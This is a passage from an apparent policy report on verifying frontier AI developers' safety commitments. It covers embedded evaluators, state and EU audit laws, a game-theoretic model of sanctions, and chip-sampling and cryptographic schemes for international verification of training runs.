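Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company, because bank examiners have larger teams and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents and to leave some things unreviewed.

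Krell is right that six people can't read everything, but a small team can still find a widespread problem if it chooses what to read. If the team reads a random 5 percent of a company's internal reports, and 20 of the reports reveal the same problem, it has a 64 percent chance of reading at least one of them. If only one report reveals the problem, the chance is 5 percent. Sampling is therefore much better at finding a habit than a single serious act. It works only if the company doesn't steer the team away from the relevant files, so broad access matters more than the number of evaluators.

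Reliance on the company's consent is harder to fix. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and write much of the contract. An evaluator that offends the company may not be invited back, and other evaluators will notice. METR reduces one source of pressure by relying on donations and taking no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role, by contrast, looks a lot like contract work, since OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings. But he also notes a report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence.

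METR has so far been willing to criticise its hosts. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. Anthropic still gave METR more access later in the year. This is encouraging evidence about one evaluator and one company in a year of intense public attention. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if METR found something that threatened a product launch or a share sale. Anthropic was planning a very large share sale when the November assessment appeared.

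If a company expelled its evaluators, the expulsion would be public, and competitors could treat it as a warning, much as the United States did when Russia refused to admit inspectors under New START. But competitors would have no equivalent of the satellites the United States could still use to monitor Russia's nuclear forces.

### What a rival could learn

Accurate monitoring makes early compliance more attractive only when there is some restraint to observe. Another developer deciding whether to slow down might read the November assessment to find out whether Anthropic is doing so. It would learn that Anthropic has unreleased models that score better than its public ones, that their capabilities are growing about twice as fast as before, and that METR expects no obvious obstacle in the next year. This should lower the developer's estimate of p, the probability from the first section that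 the other party will comply. Anthropic had broken no agreement, because there was none, and it announced the postponement of its next training run only at the end of November.

The closest thing to a limit in the assessment was the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research in Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. But this is not an agreed limit, because Anthropic sets and interprets the threshold itself and can rewrite it, as it did in February. OpenAI's assessors are studying whether its models are safe to train and use, not whether the company is keeping to an agreed limit. A company could pass all of those tests while developing as fast as it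 liked.

A limit on the rate of progress would also be hard to judge with METR's present method. Suppose several companies had agreed to develop no faster than 1.5 times the old rate. Anthropic would be in violation under the main estimate of 1.9, but not under the analysis that includes other developers' models, which gives 1.4. An agreement would have to specify the method in advance, or the parties would argue about the statistics behind every finding.

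Delay is another problem. METR's study lasted about 11 weeks, and the report appeared a week later. Suppose two companies had agreed to halve their pace, but one kept going at full speed from the day such a study began. By the time the report came out, the cheat would have done 12 weeks' work and the honest company six. The honest company could then speed up again, but would start six weeks behind. If evaluators reported every four weeks, the gap would be two weeks. An embedded team is much better placed than a one-off study to report that quickly, since it is already inside and, under METR's terms at Anthropic, doesn't need approval to publish.

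METR now has agreements with both companies, so it is partway to being the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed. But the agreements are separate, and neither company has promised to act on what METR finds at the other.

The redactions would be less of an obstacle if the companies agreed on a limit, because a rival would mainly need to know whether the limit had been kept. Under New START, inspectors counted covered warheads without seeing their design. METR could similarly confirm that Anthropic had not begun training its next model before January, without revealing how the model works or why research has sped up. OpenAI would need to accept an equivalent check before either company could rely on the other's restraint.

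## Audit laws, certification and the White House Accord

Anthropic and OpenAI admit evaluators under contracts that either company can decline to renew, and their competitors don't have to admit any. A law requiring access removes that choice and can also protect a company that complies early, because it binds the company's domestic competitors at the same time.

Suppose safety measures cost a company $30 million a year, and the resulting delays cost it another $200 million in lost sales, three-quarters of which go to domestic rivals. If a law imposes the same measures on every domestic company, those rivals face the same delays, and the company loses only the $50 million in sales that goes to foreign rivals. Its total cost falls from $230 million to $80 million. It also no longer has to guess whether each domestic rival will choose restraint, although it still has to judge whether the government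 will enforce the law.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a similar reason for acting. It notes that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them disclosed enough. The law requires those that disclosed too little to match the others.

The RAISE Act does little about foreign rivals because it applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. A Chinese company that sold its model there would have to comply, but one that sold only at home, or built a model for its own government, would not. New York would also have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no American assets. The $50 million in the example therefore stays at risk, and so does anything the country might lose if a foreign state got far ahead.

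### Rules that companies write for themselves

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). In September California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors. The European Union's older AI Act covers far more than the most advanced models but has a chapter on them.

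| | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | AI auditors | Companies that put such models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| Who checks | An independent auditor, every year | A state office, from the company's reports | An auditor, if the developer hires one | The European Commission or experts it appoints |
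| Who chooses and pays the checker | The developer | The state, which charges developers for its costs | The developer | The Commission |
| What is checked | Compliance with the law and with the developer's own framework | Published documents and incident reports | Risks, or compliance with other state laws | Compliance with the Act and serious risks from the model |
| Largest penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same | The auditor loses its designation or registration | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
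| Start | State filings in 2027, frameworks and audits in 2028 | 1 January 2027 | Criteria for auditors by 2028, compulsory registration in 2029 | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created a national standard in practice, because developers operate in all three states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. The Illinois and New York texts support the first view on most points. They define a dangerous model, a large developer and a catastrophe in nearly identical words, and they set the same fines. California's transparency law, in force since January 2026, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The main difference is that only Illinois requires an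 audit.

Illinois and New York require large developers to publish and follow a framework for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. The laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. These summaries could give officials early warning about unreleased models, but rival developers will not see them.

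In both states, the developer sets its own thresholds, and the state can fine it for ignoring them. Neither state decides how capable a model may become or when a company must stop. The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under such a law, Anthropic could still have dropped its pause pledge in February 2026 if it had explained why.

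The fines may discourage companies from making firm promises. A company whose framework commits it to stop training at some threshold risks a penalty if it continues, while one that promises only to review the situation risks almost nothing. These laws make strict promises more believable to competitors, but they don't require companies to make them.

The fines are also small. A $3 million fine equals about 43 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $36.5 billion a year, and about two days' revenue for one that only just crosses the $500 million line. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and neither law lets competitors or injured people sue over a violation. The laws that the three states passed in 2026 have no enforcement record, because their duties begin in 2027 or later.

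### What the Illinois auditor can see

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls independent verification the law's significant new requirement, since earlier rules relied mostly on what developers reported about themselves. From 2028 each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

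The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, and may forbid copying and note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any important deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor must sign the report.

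The developer must publish a summary and the report itself within 30 days, but it may first remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state is also entitled only to a redacted report, although the law exempts unredacted reports from public-records requests, which implies that officials may sometimes hold one. Unlike METR's contract with Anthropic, the law does not expressly let the auditor tell readers that it disagrees with a redaction.

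An annual audit is a slow way to protect an honest competitor. If a developer breaks its framework a week after one audit ends, nobody outside may learn of it until the next year's audit, and publication can take another month. An embedded team could report the same violation within weeks. Annual audits are better suited to finding habits, such as regularly skipping the company's own tests before using a model internally.

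The law also protects employees who report problems. Those whose job involves managing safety incidents can report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities or to certain people within the company. Other employees can report violations under the state's Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amends to forbid retaliation against those who do so in good faith. SB 315 doesn't list outside evaluators among the people safety staff may report to, so its protection may not have covered the conversations with METR and Redwood that became part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals.

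### The safe harbour that California dropped

A safe harbour rewards a company for complying, whatever its rivals do. The 2025 draft of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general authorise private bodies to certify AI models. The law firm Pillsbury called the protection for certified developers "a powerful affirmative defense against civil liability". If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing proved otherwise. The versions of the bill collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that lawmakers later removed this presumption.

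A mid-2026 draft offered a different reward. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a new commission would have written minimum standards and, for systems that substantially exceeded them, "advanced safety" standards. An early complier could have used the higher standard to show customers that it had done more than the law required, but that provision was also dropped.

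The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no longer includes a safe harbour. The law requires a state agency to write criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", but it doesn't require any developer to use one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary.

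An invented example shows how much weaker the incentive has become. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of facing a $5 billion lawsuit, and would lose it half the time. Its expected loss is $50 million a year. If a presumption of reasonable care cut its chance of losing to 20 percent, certification would save it $30 million a year, whether or not any rival was certified. If an audit that counts only as evidence cut that chance to 45 percent, it would save $5 million a year, which might be less than the audit costs.

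There were good reasons to remove the presumption. It would have made compensation harder for injured people to win, and it would have been only as reliable as the certifiers. Private certifiers that compete for customers have a reason to be lenient, and under a safe harbour their lenient certificates would also have protected careless companies in court.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February as SB 3444, would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, as long as they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. It would have rewarded publication without requiring anyone to check that the protocol was any good. SB 315, which Illinois did enact, leaves existing rights to sue unchanged.

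From 2029, California's AB 1405 requires auditors to register before selling or carrying out any audit that a company needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from checking their own work and from assigning people who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous year. Auditors must also list any gaps in their access, but their reports go to the company, and the law doesn't require publication.

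An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company later can still have a reason to please it. The state can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

### A regulator that chooses its own experts

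The EU AI Act gives the European Commission more power over these companies than any American state has. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself or through experts it appoints. It can also order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

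The company that earns $100 million a day could face a fine of about $1.1 billion, or 11 days' revenue. But the Commission has been able to impose such fines only since 2 August 2026, so any case would be at most four months old in early December. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they are meeting their duties under the Act. It asks developers of the riskiest models to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, but the Act still applies to it, which limits what a company can gain by refusing.

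The Act applies to foreign companies as well as European ones, so an American developer that sells in Europe has some assurance that a Chinese competitor there faces the same duties. But the EU's power comes from access to its market, so it has little influence over a developer that doesn't want European customers and none over a foreign military programme.

### What six companies promised at the White House

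On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to set up internal controls, appoint an external auditor and give a board committee a role in oversight. The Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to the Associated Press, he said the companies would "self-police".

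Trump said he would name someone to oversee the Accord. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". OpenAI linked its November agreements with outside assessors to the Accord, while Anthropic's arrangement with METR followed from a promise Amodei had made before the signing.

The six companies signed the Accord together, so none had to go first, an advantage that a law also has. But no Chinese developer signed, and the Accord sets no penalty for breaking a promise. Without a penalty, it doesn't change T, the first section's symbol for the payoff from racing while others hold back. It also commits companies to little that would make them fall behind. Hiring an auditor costs money and exposes secrets, but it doesn't slow development unless the company has to act on what the auditor finds.

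State law could give the Accord some force. Once their rules take effect, Illinois and New York could fine a signatory that wrote its promise to use an external auditor into its published safety framework and then broke it. But the Accord cannot replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard instead of its own only if that standard *requires* independent audits at least equivalent to the state's.

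### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Illinois lets each developer choose and pay its own auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat had the same arrangement for polluting factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment there that showed how badly this arrangement could work.

Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire an outside auditor every year. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 such factories. They randomly chose about half to stay under the old system as a comparison group. For the other half, they changed the auditors' incentives in several ways over two years:

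- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke). Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, as would be expected if auditors were inventing them to suit their clients. Across the pollutants tested, about 29 percent of readings wrongly showed that a factory was complying. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent, which would leave them at roughly 6 percent of readings.

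Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the problem lay largely in the incentives rather than the auditors' skill. Factories under the new system reduced their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest factories. The law and the fines had not changed, but more truthful audits had made it riskier to pollute heavily.

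Going by the particulate figures, the old system caught at most 7 of every 59 violators, or about 12 percent. In the first section's example, a penalty of 2.5 and an 80 percent chance of detection lowered T from 5 to 3. With a 12 percent chance, T would fall only to 4.7, still more than the 4 that each side gets from mutual restraint, so the two parties would remain in a prisoner's dilemma.

Illinois has adopted none of the four changes made in Gujarat. Its ban on fees that depend on the result addresses only the crudest form of pressure. Even if the fee for its first report is fixed, an auditor that makes $500,000 a year in profit from a client and hopes to keep that client for ten years could lose $4.5 million in future profit if the report displeases the client. California will vet auditors and can investigate complaints, but it won't routinely repeat their work, and developers will still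 choose them. The EU comes closest to Gujarat's approach because the Commission can select and pay the experts it sends in, though it doesn't have to evaluate every model.

The comparison has limits. An engineer can measure the same chimney twice and compare the results, but two competent auditors might disagree about whether an AI developer has "substantially complied" with a framework full of general language. Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign at random, while very few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models. A developer might reasonably fear sending its secrets to an auditor it had not vetted. A state could partly address this fear by letting developers reject auditors with a real conflict of interest, then choosing at random from the rest.

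The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show precisely how much each contributed. A reform that copied only the central fund, for example, might achieve much less.

### Fines, detection and the decision to join

A company can't opt out of the law where it operates, but it can stay out of a voluntary scheme such as California's certification or a future agreement between developers. A voluntary scheme must therefore satisfy both the participation condition (companies choose to join) and the compliance condition (those that join follow the rules). A simple model published in 2026 shows why a regulator that relies on heavier fines can secure compliance but discourage companies from joining.

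In the model, a developer can stay outside, join and follow the rules, or join and secretly cheat. Staying outside is worth 0. The other quantities are:

- V, the value of membership
- C, the cost of following the rules
- G, the extra gain from cheating
- H, the cost of hiding it
- L, the loss from a sanction, such as a fine or a lost licence
- d, the chance of a sanction for a cheat
- f, the chance of a sanction for an honest member, because of a false alarm.

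Following the rules is worth V − C − fL, while cheating is worth V + G − H − dL. Honest membership is therefore better than cheating if

(d − f)L > G + C − H

and better than staying outside if

V − C − fL > 0.

The first condition sets a minimum for the sanction and the second sets a maximum:

(G + C − H)/(d − f) < L < (V − C)/f.

The fine has a maximum because honest members sometimes pay it too. A larger fine deters cheating, but it also makes every false alarm more expensive, so a careful company may prefer not to join.

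The model's example uses V = 0.48, C = 0.20, G = 0.35, H = 0.10, d = 0.50 and f = 0.06. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real scheme. They give a minimum sanction of 1.02 and a maximum of 4.67. At a sanction of 1.46, following the rules is worth 0.192 more than either cheating or staying outside. The next table shows how these two margins change when one input falls or rises by half.

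| Input changed | Margin over cheating: input down 50% | Input up 50% | Margin over staying out: input down 50% | Input up 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanction (L) | −0.129 | 0.514 | 0.236 | 0.149 |
| Chance of catching a cheat (d) | −0.173 | 0.557 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| False alarms (f) | 0.236 | 0.149 | 0.236 | 0.149 |
| Gain from cheating (G) | 0.367 | 0.017 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Cost of following the rules (C) | 0.292 | 0.092 | 0.292 | 0.092 |
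| Cost of hiding a violation (H) | 0.142 | 0.242 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Value of membership (V) | 0.192 | 0.192 | −0.048 | 0.432 |

Raising the sanction by half makes cheating less attractive but reduces the benefit of joining from 0.192 to 0.149. A sanction of 5 would strongly deter cheating, but no honest company would join. Better detection deters cheating without discouraging honest members, and fewer false alarms make cheating less attractive and joining more attractive.

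Membership is worth more as the scheme covers more of the industry. In the example, V is 0.80 multiplied by the share of advanced AI capacity that the scheme covers and can credibly verify. That share starts at 60 percent, and joining stops being worthwhile if it falls to 36 percent or less. The first few members would therefore lose by joining, as would the first countries in Barrett's model if there were no entry threshold. A safe harbour could make up for this by benefiting even the first member. By dropping the presumption of reasonable care, California removed one of the main reasons for a developer to seek certification before its rivals.

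The model covers one developer making one decision, and its starting values were chosen to make the two margins equal. With other values, one condition could fail well before the other. The model also changes one input at a time, although better detection may require more intrusive inspections. Suppose raising d from 0.50 to 0.75 exposed secrets worth 0.20 to each member. The margin over cheating would rise to 0.557, but the margin over staying outside would fall to −0.008, and no honest company would join.

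Poor auditing can leave a regulator with no workable fine. If auditors caught only 12 percent of cheats, as the old system in Gujarat did at best, and the other inputs stayed the same, the minimum sanction would rise from 1.02 to 7.5. The maximum is 4.67, so any fine large enough to deter cheats would also keep honest companies out.

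## Proposals for states to verify each other's large AI training runs

A state can't use audit laws to check what a foreign government builds for itself, so it needs evidence from a rival's data centres if it wants assurance about the rival's AI programme. Researchers have proposed many ways to collect this evidence, but few are ready to use.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a demanding test case in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that exceeded a set amount of computation on specified chips, and would let monitors follow it. Undeclared runs above the threshold would violate the agreement. National law would require companies to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat run jointly by both governments would compare these records with chip inventories and request access if the two did not match.

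This agreement would only give each country warning of what the other was building, without slowing either down. Daley considers this a weaker bargain than a limit on capabilities, but still a useful one. He thinks it is most plausible if neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. A country that expected its lead to bring lasting dominance would lose by giving warning, so it would not meet the participation condition however good the monitoring was.

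The two governments would also have to choose a threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Four of them limit the computation in one training run, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The examples below use 10²⁶, the figure in the Illinois and New York laws.

### Why chips are easier to observe than algorithms

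Chips are easier to track than algorithms, which a thief can copy onto a memory stick without removing the original. They are physical objects with serial numbers, and a large training run needs thousands of them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that advanced chips require, that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, and that three companies make the fast memory. Inspectors could therefore register most new AI chips at a handful of sites. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they need a lot of power and bulky cooling equipment that satellites can see.

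But it is much harder to tell what the chips are doing. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (2025) that computations leave no physical traces. Uranium left particles in the emptied Iranian warehouse, but a chip that trained a prohibited model last month looks the same as one that forecast the weather.

Electricity meters help only a little. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that training draws high power for long periods, but so do climate simulations and financial modelling. It found no published study of how often a power-based test would mistake such work for AI training. Without such a study, governments can't know how often they would wrongly accuse each other. This matters because a high enough false alarm rate made compliance pointless in the first section's example.

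Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem into four claims that a monitor has to check:

- The declared run happened as the developer described it.
- The run followed the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large job in secret.
- There are no large undeclared collections of chips.

### Following one declared run

Suppose an American company declares a 90-day run on 50,000 chips, in a data centre that holds 60,000. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the run could reach 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations, almost four times the threshold.

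The company first gives the secretariat the serial numbers of all 60,000 chips. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras to show whether any leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could begin such counts immediately if they let inspectors in. Later, servers around the world could verify each chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies. That would reduce the need for visits, but only if nobody could extract the secret digital key each chip uses to sign its replies.

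Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme in which software built into each chip would briefly pause the chip at random times, copy the weights in its memory and compute a hash of them. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. The chip would store the hash, and the company would keep the weights.

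The company would also keep a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. These almost entirely determine the weights at any point in training. Shavit therefore thinks it would be very hard to invent a false transcript that led to the same weights, though he presents this as plausible rather than proven.

To test the transcript, the secretariat would pick parts of it at random and repeat those computations on a secure machine. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original. The results wouldn't match exactly, because chips introduce tiny differences in rounding and timing, so the parties would have to agree on a tolerance. If it is too strict, honest companies will fail the test, and if it is too loose, a forged transcript may pass.

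The secretariat still has to account for the other 10,000 chips. Over 90 days the data centre has 5.4 million chip-days available, and the declared run uses 4.5 million. Suppose verified records of ordinary work, such as answering customers' questions, account for another 850,000. That leaves 50,000 chip-days unexplained. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need 1.16 million chip-days even at full speed, so nobody can have hidden one in the data centre.

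This method, known as compute accounting, is much harder to apply to a whole country. A country with five million chips would have 450 million chip-days in the same period. An error of 1 percent would be 4.5 million chip-days, enough for almost four runs at the threshold. Baker and colleagues accept that methods based on outside measurements suit agreements in which a small share of undeclared computing does not matter much.

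Limiting the connections between chips could reduce the amount of work to account for. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry written answers to customers, but not the constant exchange of updates that a large training run normally needs. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. If the company's other 10,000 chips were connected this way, the secretariat would need to know much less about what they did.

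Inspectors would also examine a random sample of chips. They would confirm the serial numbers, collect the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. If the company did not want foreigners in its data centre, it could send the selected chips to a neutral site.

Employees could reveal violations that the equipment missed. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between staff and monitors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, and a secret becomes harder to keep as more people share it. But a secret project could involve far fewer people, and AI may take over more of the work. Employees may also fear retaliation, which can go beyond dismissal when the employee reports on a government.

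### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's paper introduced chip sampling. If 1 percent of a country's chips took part in a prohibited run, each randomly chosen chip has a 99 percent chance of not having been used in it. The chance that a sample of 300 chips includes none from the run is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the sample has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

| Share of chips used in the run | Chance that 300 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95 percent chance |
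|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 95 percent | About 300 |
| 0.1 percent | 26 percent | About 3,000 |
| 0.01 percent | 3 percent | About 30,000 |

The required sample size depends on the share of the country's chips used in the run, not on the total alone. A run on 1,000 chips is therefore easy to find among 100,000 chips but hard to find among 10 million.

The calculation assumes a complete inventory and authentic records. If half of the chips used in the prohibited run were missing from the inventory, the chance of finding one of the others with 300 samples would fall from 95 to 78 percent. If all were missing, sampling could not find any. Forged records would have a similar effect, because inspectors could sample a chip used in the run and find no evidence of it.

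A chip must also have stored evidence before the inspection. Shavit assumes that each chip stores a snapshot every ten days on average, which gives it about a 95 percent chance of storing at least one in a month. The possibility that a chip has stored none lowers the chance of success in the main example from 95.1 to 94.3 percent. More frequent snapshots would help a little, but each one interrupts the chip and may hold up the others working with it.

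Timing is a more serious difficulty. A snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could still have stopped below the threshold. Shavit's scheme is therefore only meant to catch runs that reach at least twice the threshold, within a set time after they end. By then the developer has a finished model, which it can copy without anyone noticing. The two countries could get earlier warning by requiring declarations at half the threshold and sampling continuously, but this would roughly double the number of inspections.

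Shavit estimated how many inspectors a worldwide scheme would need. He assumed that there would be 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, and that the scheme should have a 90 percent chance of finding a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. That would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, the scheme would need 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

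Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of advanced AI chips at 20.2 million, about twice Shavit's assumption. With his other figures unchanged, the scheme would now need about 460 inspectors. At a threshold of 10²⁶, it would need only about 46, because larger runs use more chips and are easier to find. Staff costs don't seem prohibitive for the largest runs, but they rise quickly as the threshold falls.

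The scheme also depends on hardware that many existing chips lack. Shavit had no reliable way to distinguish training from other heavy computing, so he expected some chips would have to be exempt from logging. His guarantee covers only the chips that owners let inspectors monitor.

### Six layers of verification

No single method is reliable enough for two rival states, so Baker and colleagues propose six "layers". Each layer is a set of similar methods that could check all four claims without help from the other layers. The table shows what each layer contributes and which others could compensate if it fails.

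| Layer | What it covers | How it could fail | What could still reveal a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The code and data that each chip used | A design flaw, or a manufacturer that one side distrusts | Separate taps and sensors, which don't rely on the chip |
| Network taps | Data that passes between chips | The taps miss some of the traffic | Chip records, recomputation and power readings |
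| Power and other physical sensors, with recomputation | Whether declared work explains the chips' activity | The margin of error is too wide | Chip records and network data |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an employee knows about | Few people know, or they fear punishment | Technical checks and intelligence |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies in what employees say | Employees lie convincingly | Technical checks, intelligence or a willing whistleblower |
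| National intelligence | Evidence that the other state did not offer | The other state protects its secrets, or the evidence is too sensitive to share | Inspections and the agreed technical records |

If three layers each had an even chance of catching a violation and failed independently, all three would miss it one time in eight. But their failures may not be independent. A threat that silences whistleblowers will probably also affect what employees say in interviews, and a chip missing from the inventory may have neither a tap nor a sensor. It is therefore safer to combine layers that depend on different things, such as network taps and whistleblowers, than to rely on the number of layers.

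The security features inside chips would give the most precise information, because other equipment has to infer a chip's activity from outside. But researchers working alone on small budgets have defeated the protections in leading companies' chips. These features are also the hardest to repair, because engineers can't fix many hardware flaws after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

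Taps and sensors avoid part of this problem because engineers can add them to existing chips and both sides can examine the designs. But the most thorough taps would require changes to the equipment that connects the chips, and precise accounting might need a sensor for every chip. Methods that rely on people could start soonest because they need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

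### Confirming a claim without revealing the model

Recomputation could expose a company's most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues suggest carrying it out in a facility that both sides help to secure. The monitoring side would supply and operate the computers so that it could trust the result. To keep its weights inside, the inspected side would control the building's connections and search people as they left. The facility would release only a short answer, such as whether the run matched the declaration. Covers over warheads solved a similar problem under New START, but computers add the risk that information leaks out through a cable.

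A developer can also let an evaluator test its model inside a protected part of a chip, so that neither side sees the other's material. This technology, called confidential computing, is already on sale. The UK AI Security Institute used versions of it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The partners in that pilot were willing, but under a treaty the technology would have to withstand attacks by a state that owned the chips.

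*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would hash all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The inspector would receive only the hashes. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light in two, would give the company an identical copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the company could check that nothing else had been sent. Neither side would have to trust a processor that the other had built.

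The inspector could later choose some hashes and ask the company to submit the matching data to a secure facility. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. But the device would sit at the edge of the data centre, so it could not directly record work that stayed inside.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. So far they have a design and a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built equipment that performs some of the device's functions at that speed, but the complete device still needs physical tests.

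Cryptography could reduce the need for a shared building. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could, in principle, prove that it had trained a model under the agreed rules without showing anyone the weights or the data. The inspector would check a short mathematical certificate instead of repeating the training.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) tested such proofs on a limited form of fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model by training only a small number of parameters. Each training step took about 17 or 31 seconds to prove, depending on the number of trained parameters. A laptop could check the final proof, which was about 4 megabytes, in less than a fifth of a second. At 17 seconds each, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take nearly two days. That might be acceptable for a small adjustment, but training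 a leading model from scratch involves far more computation per step.

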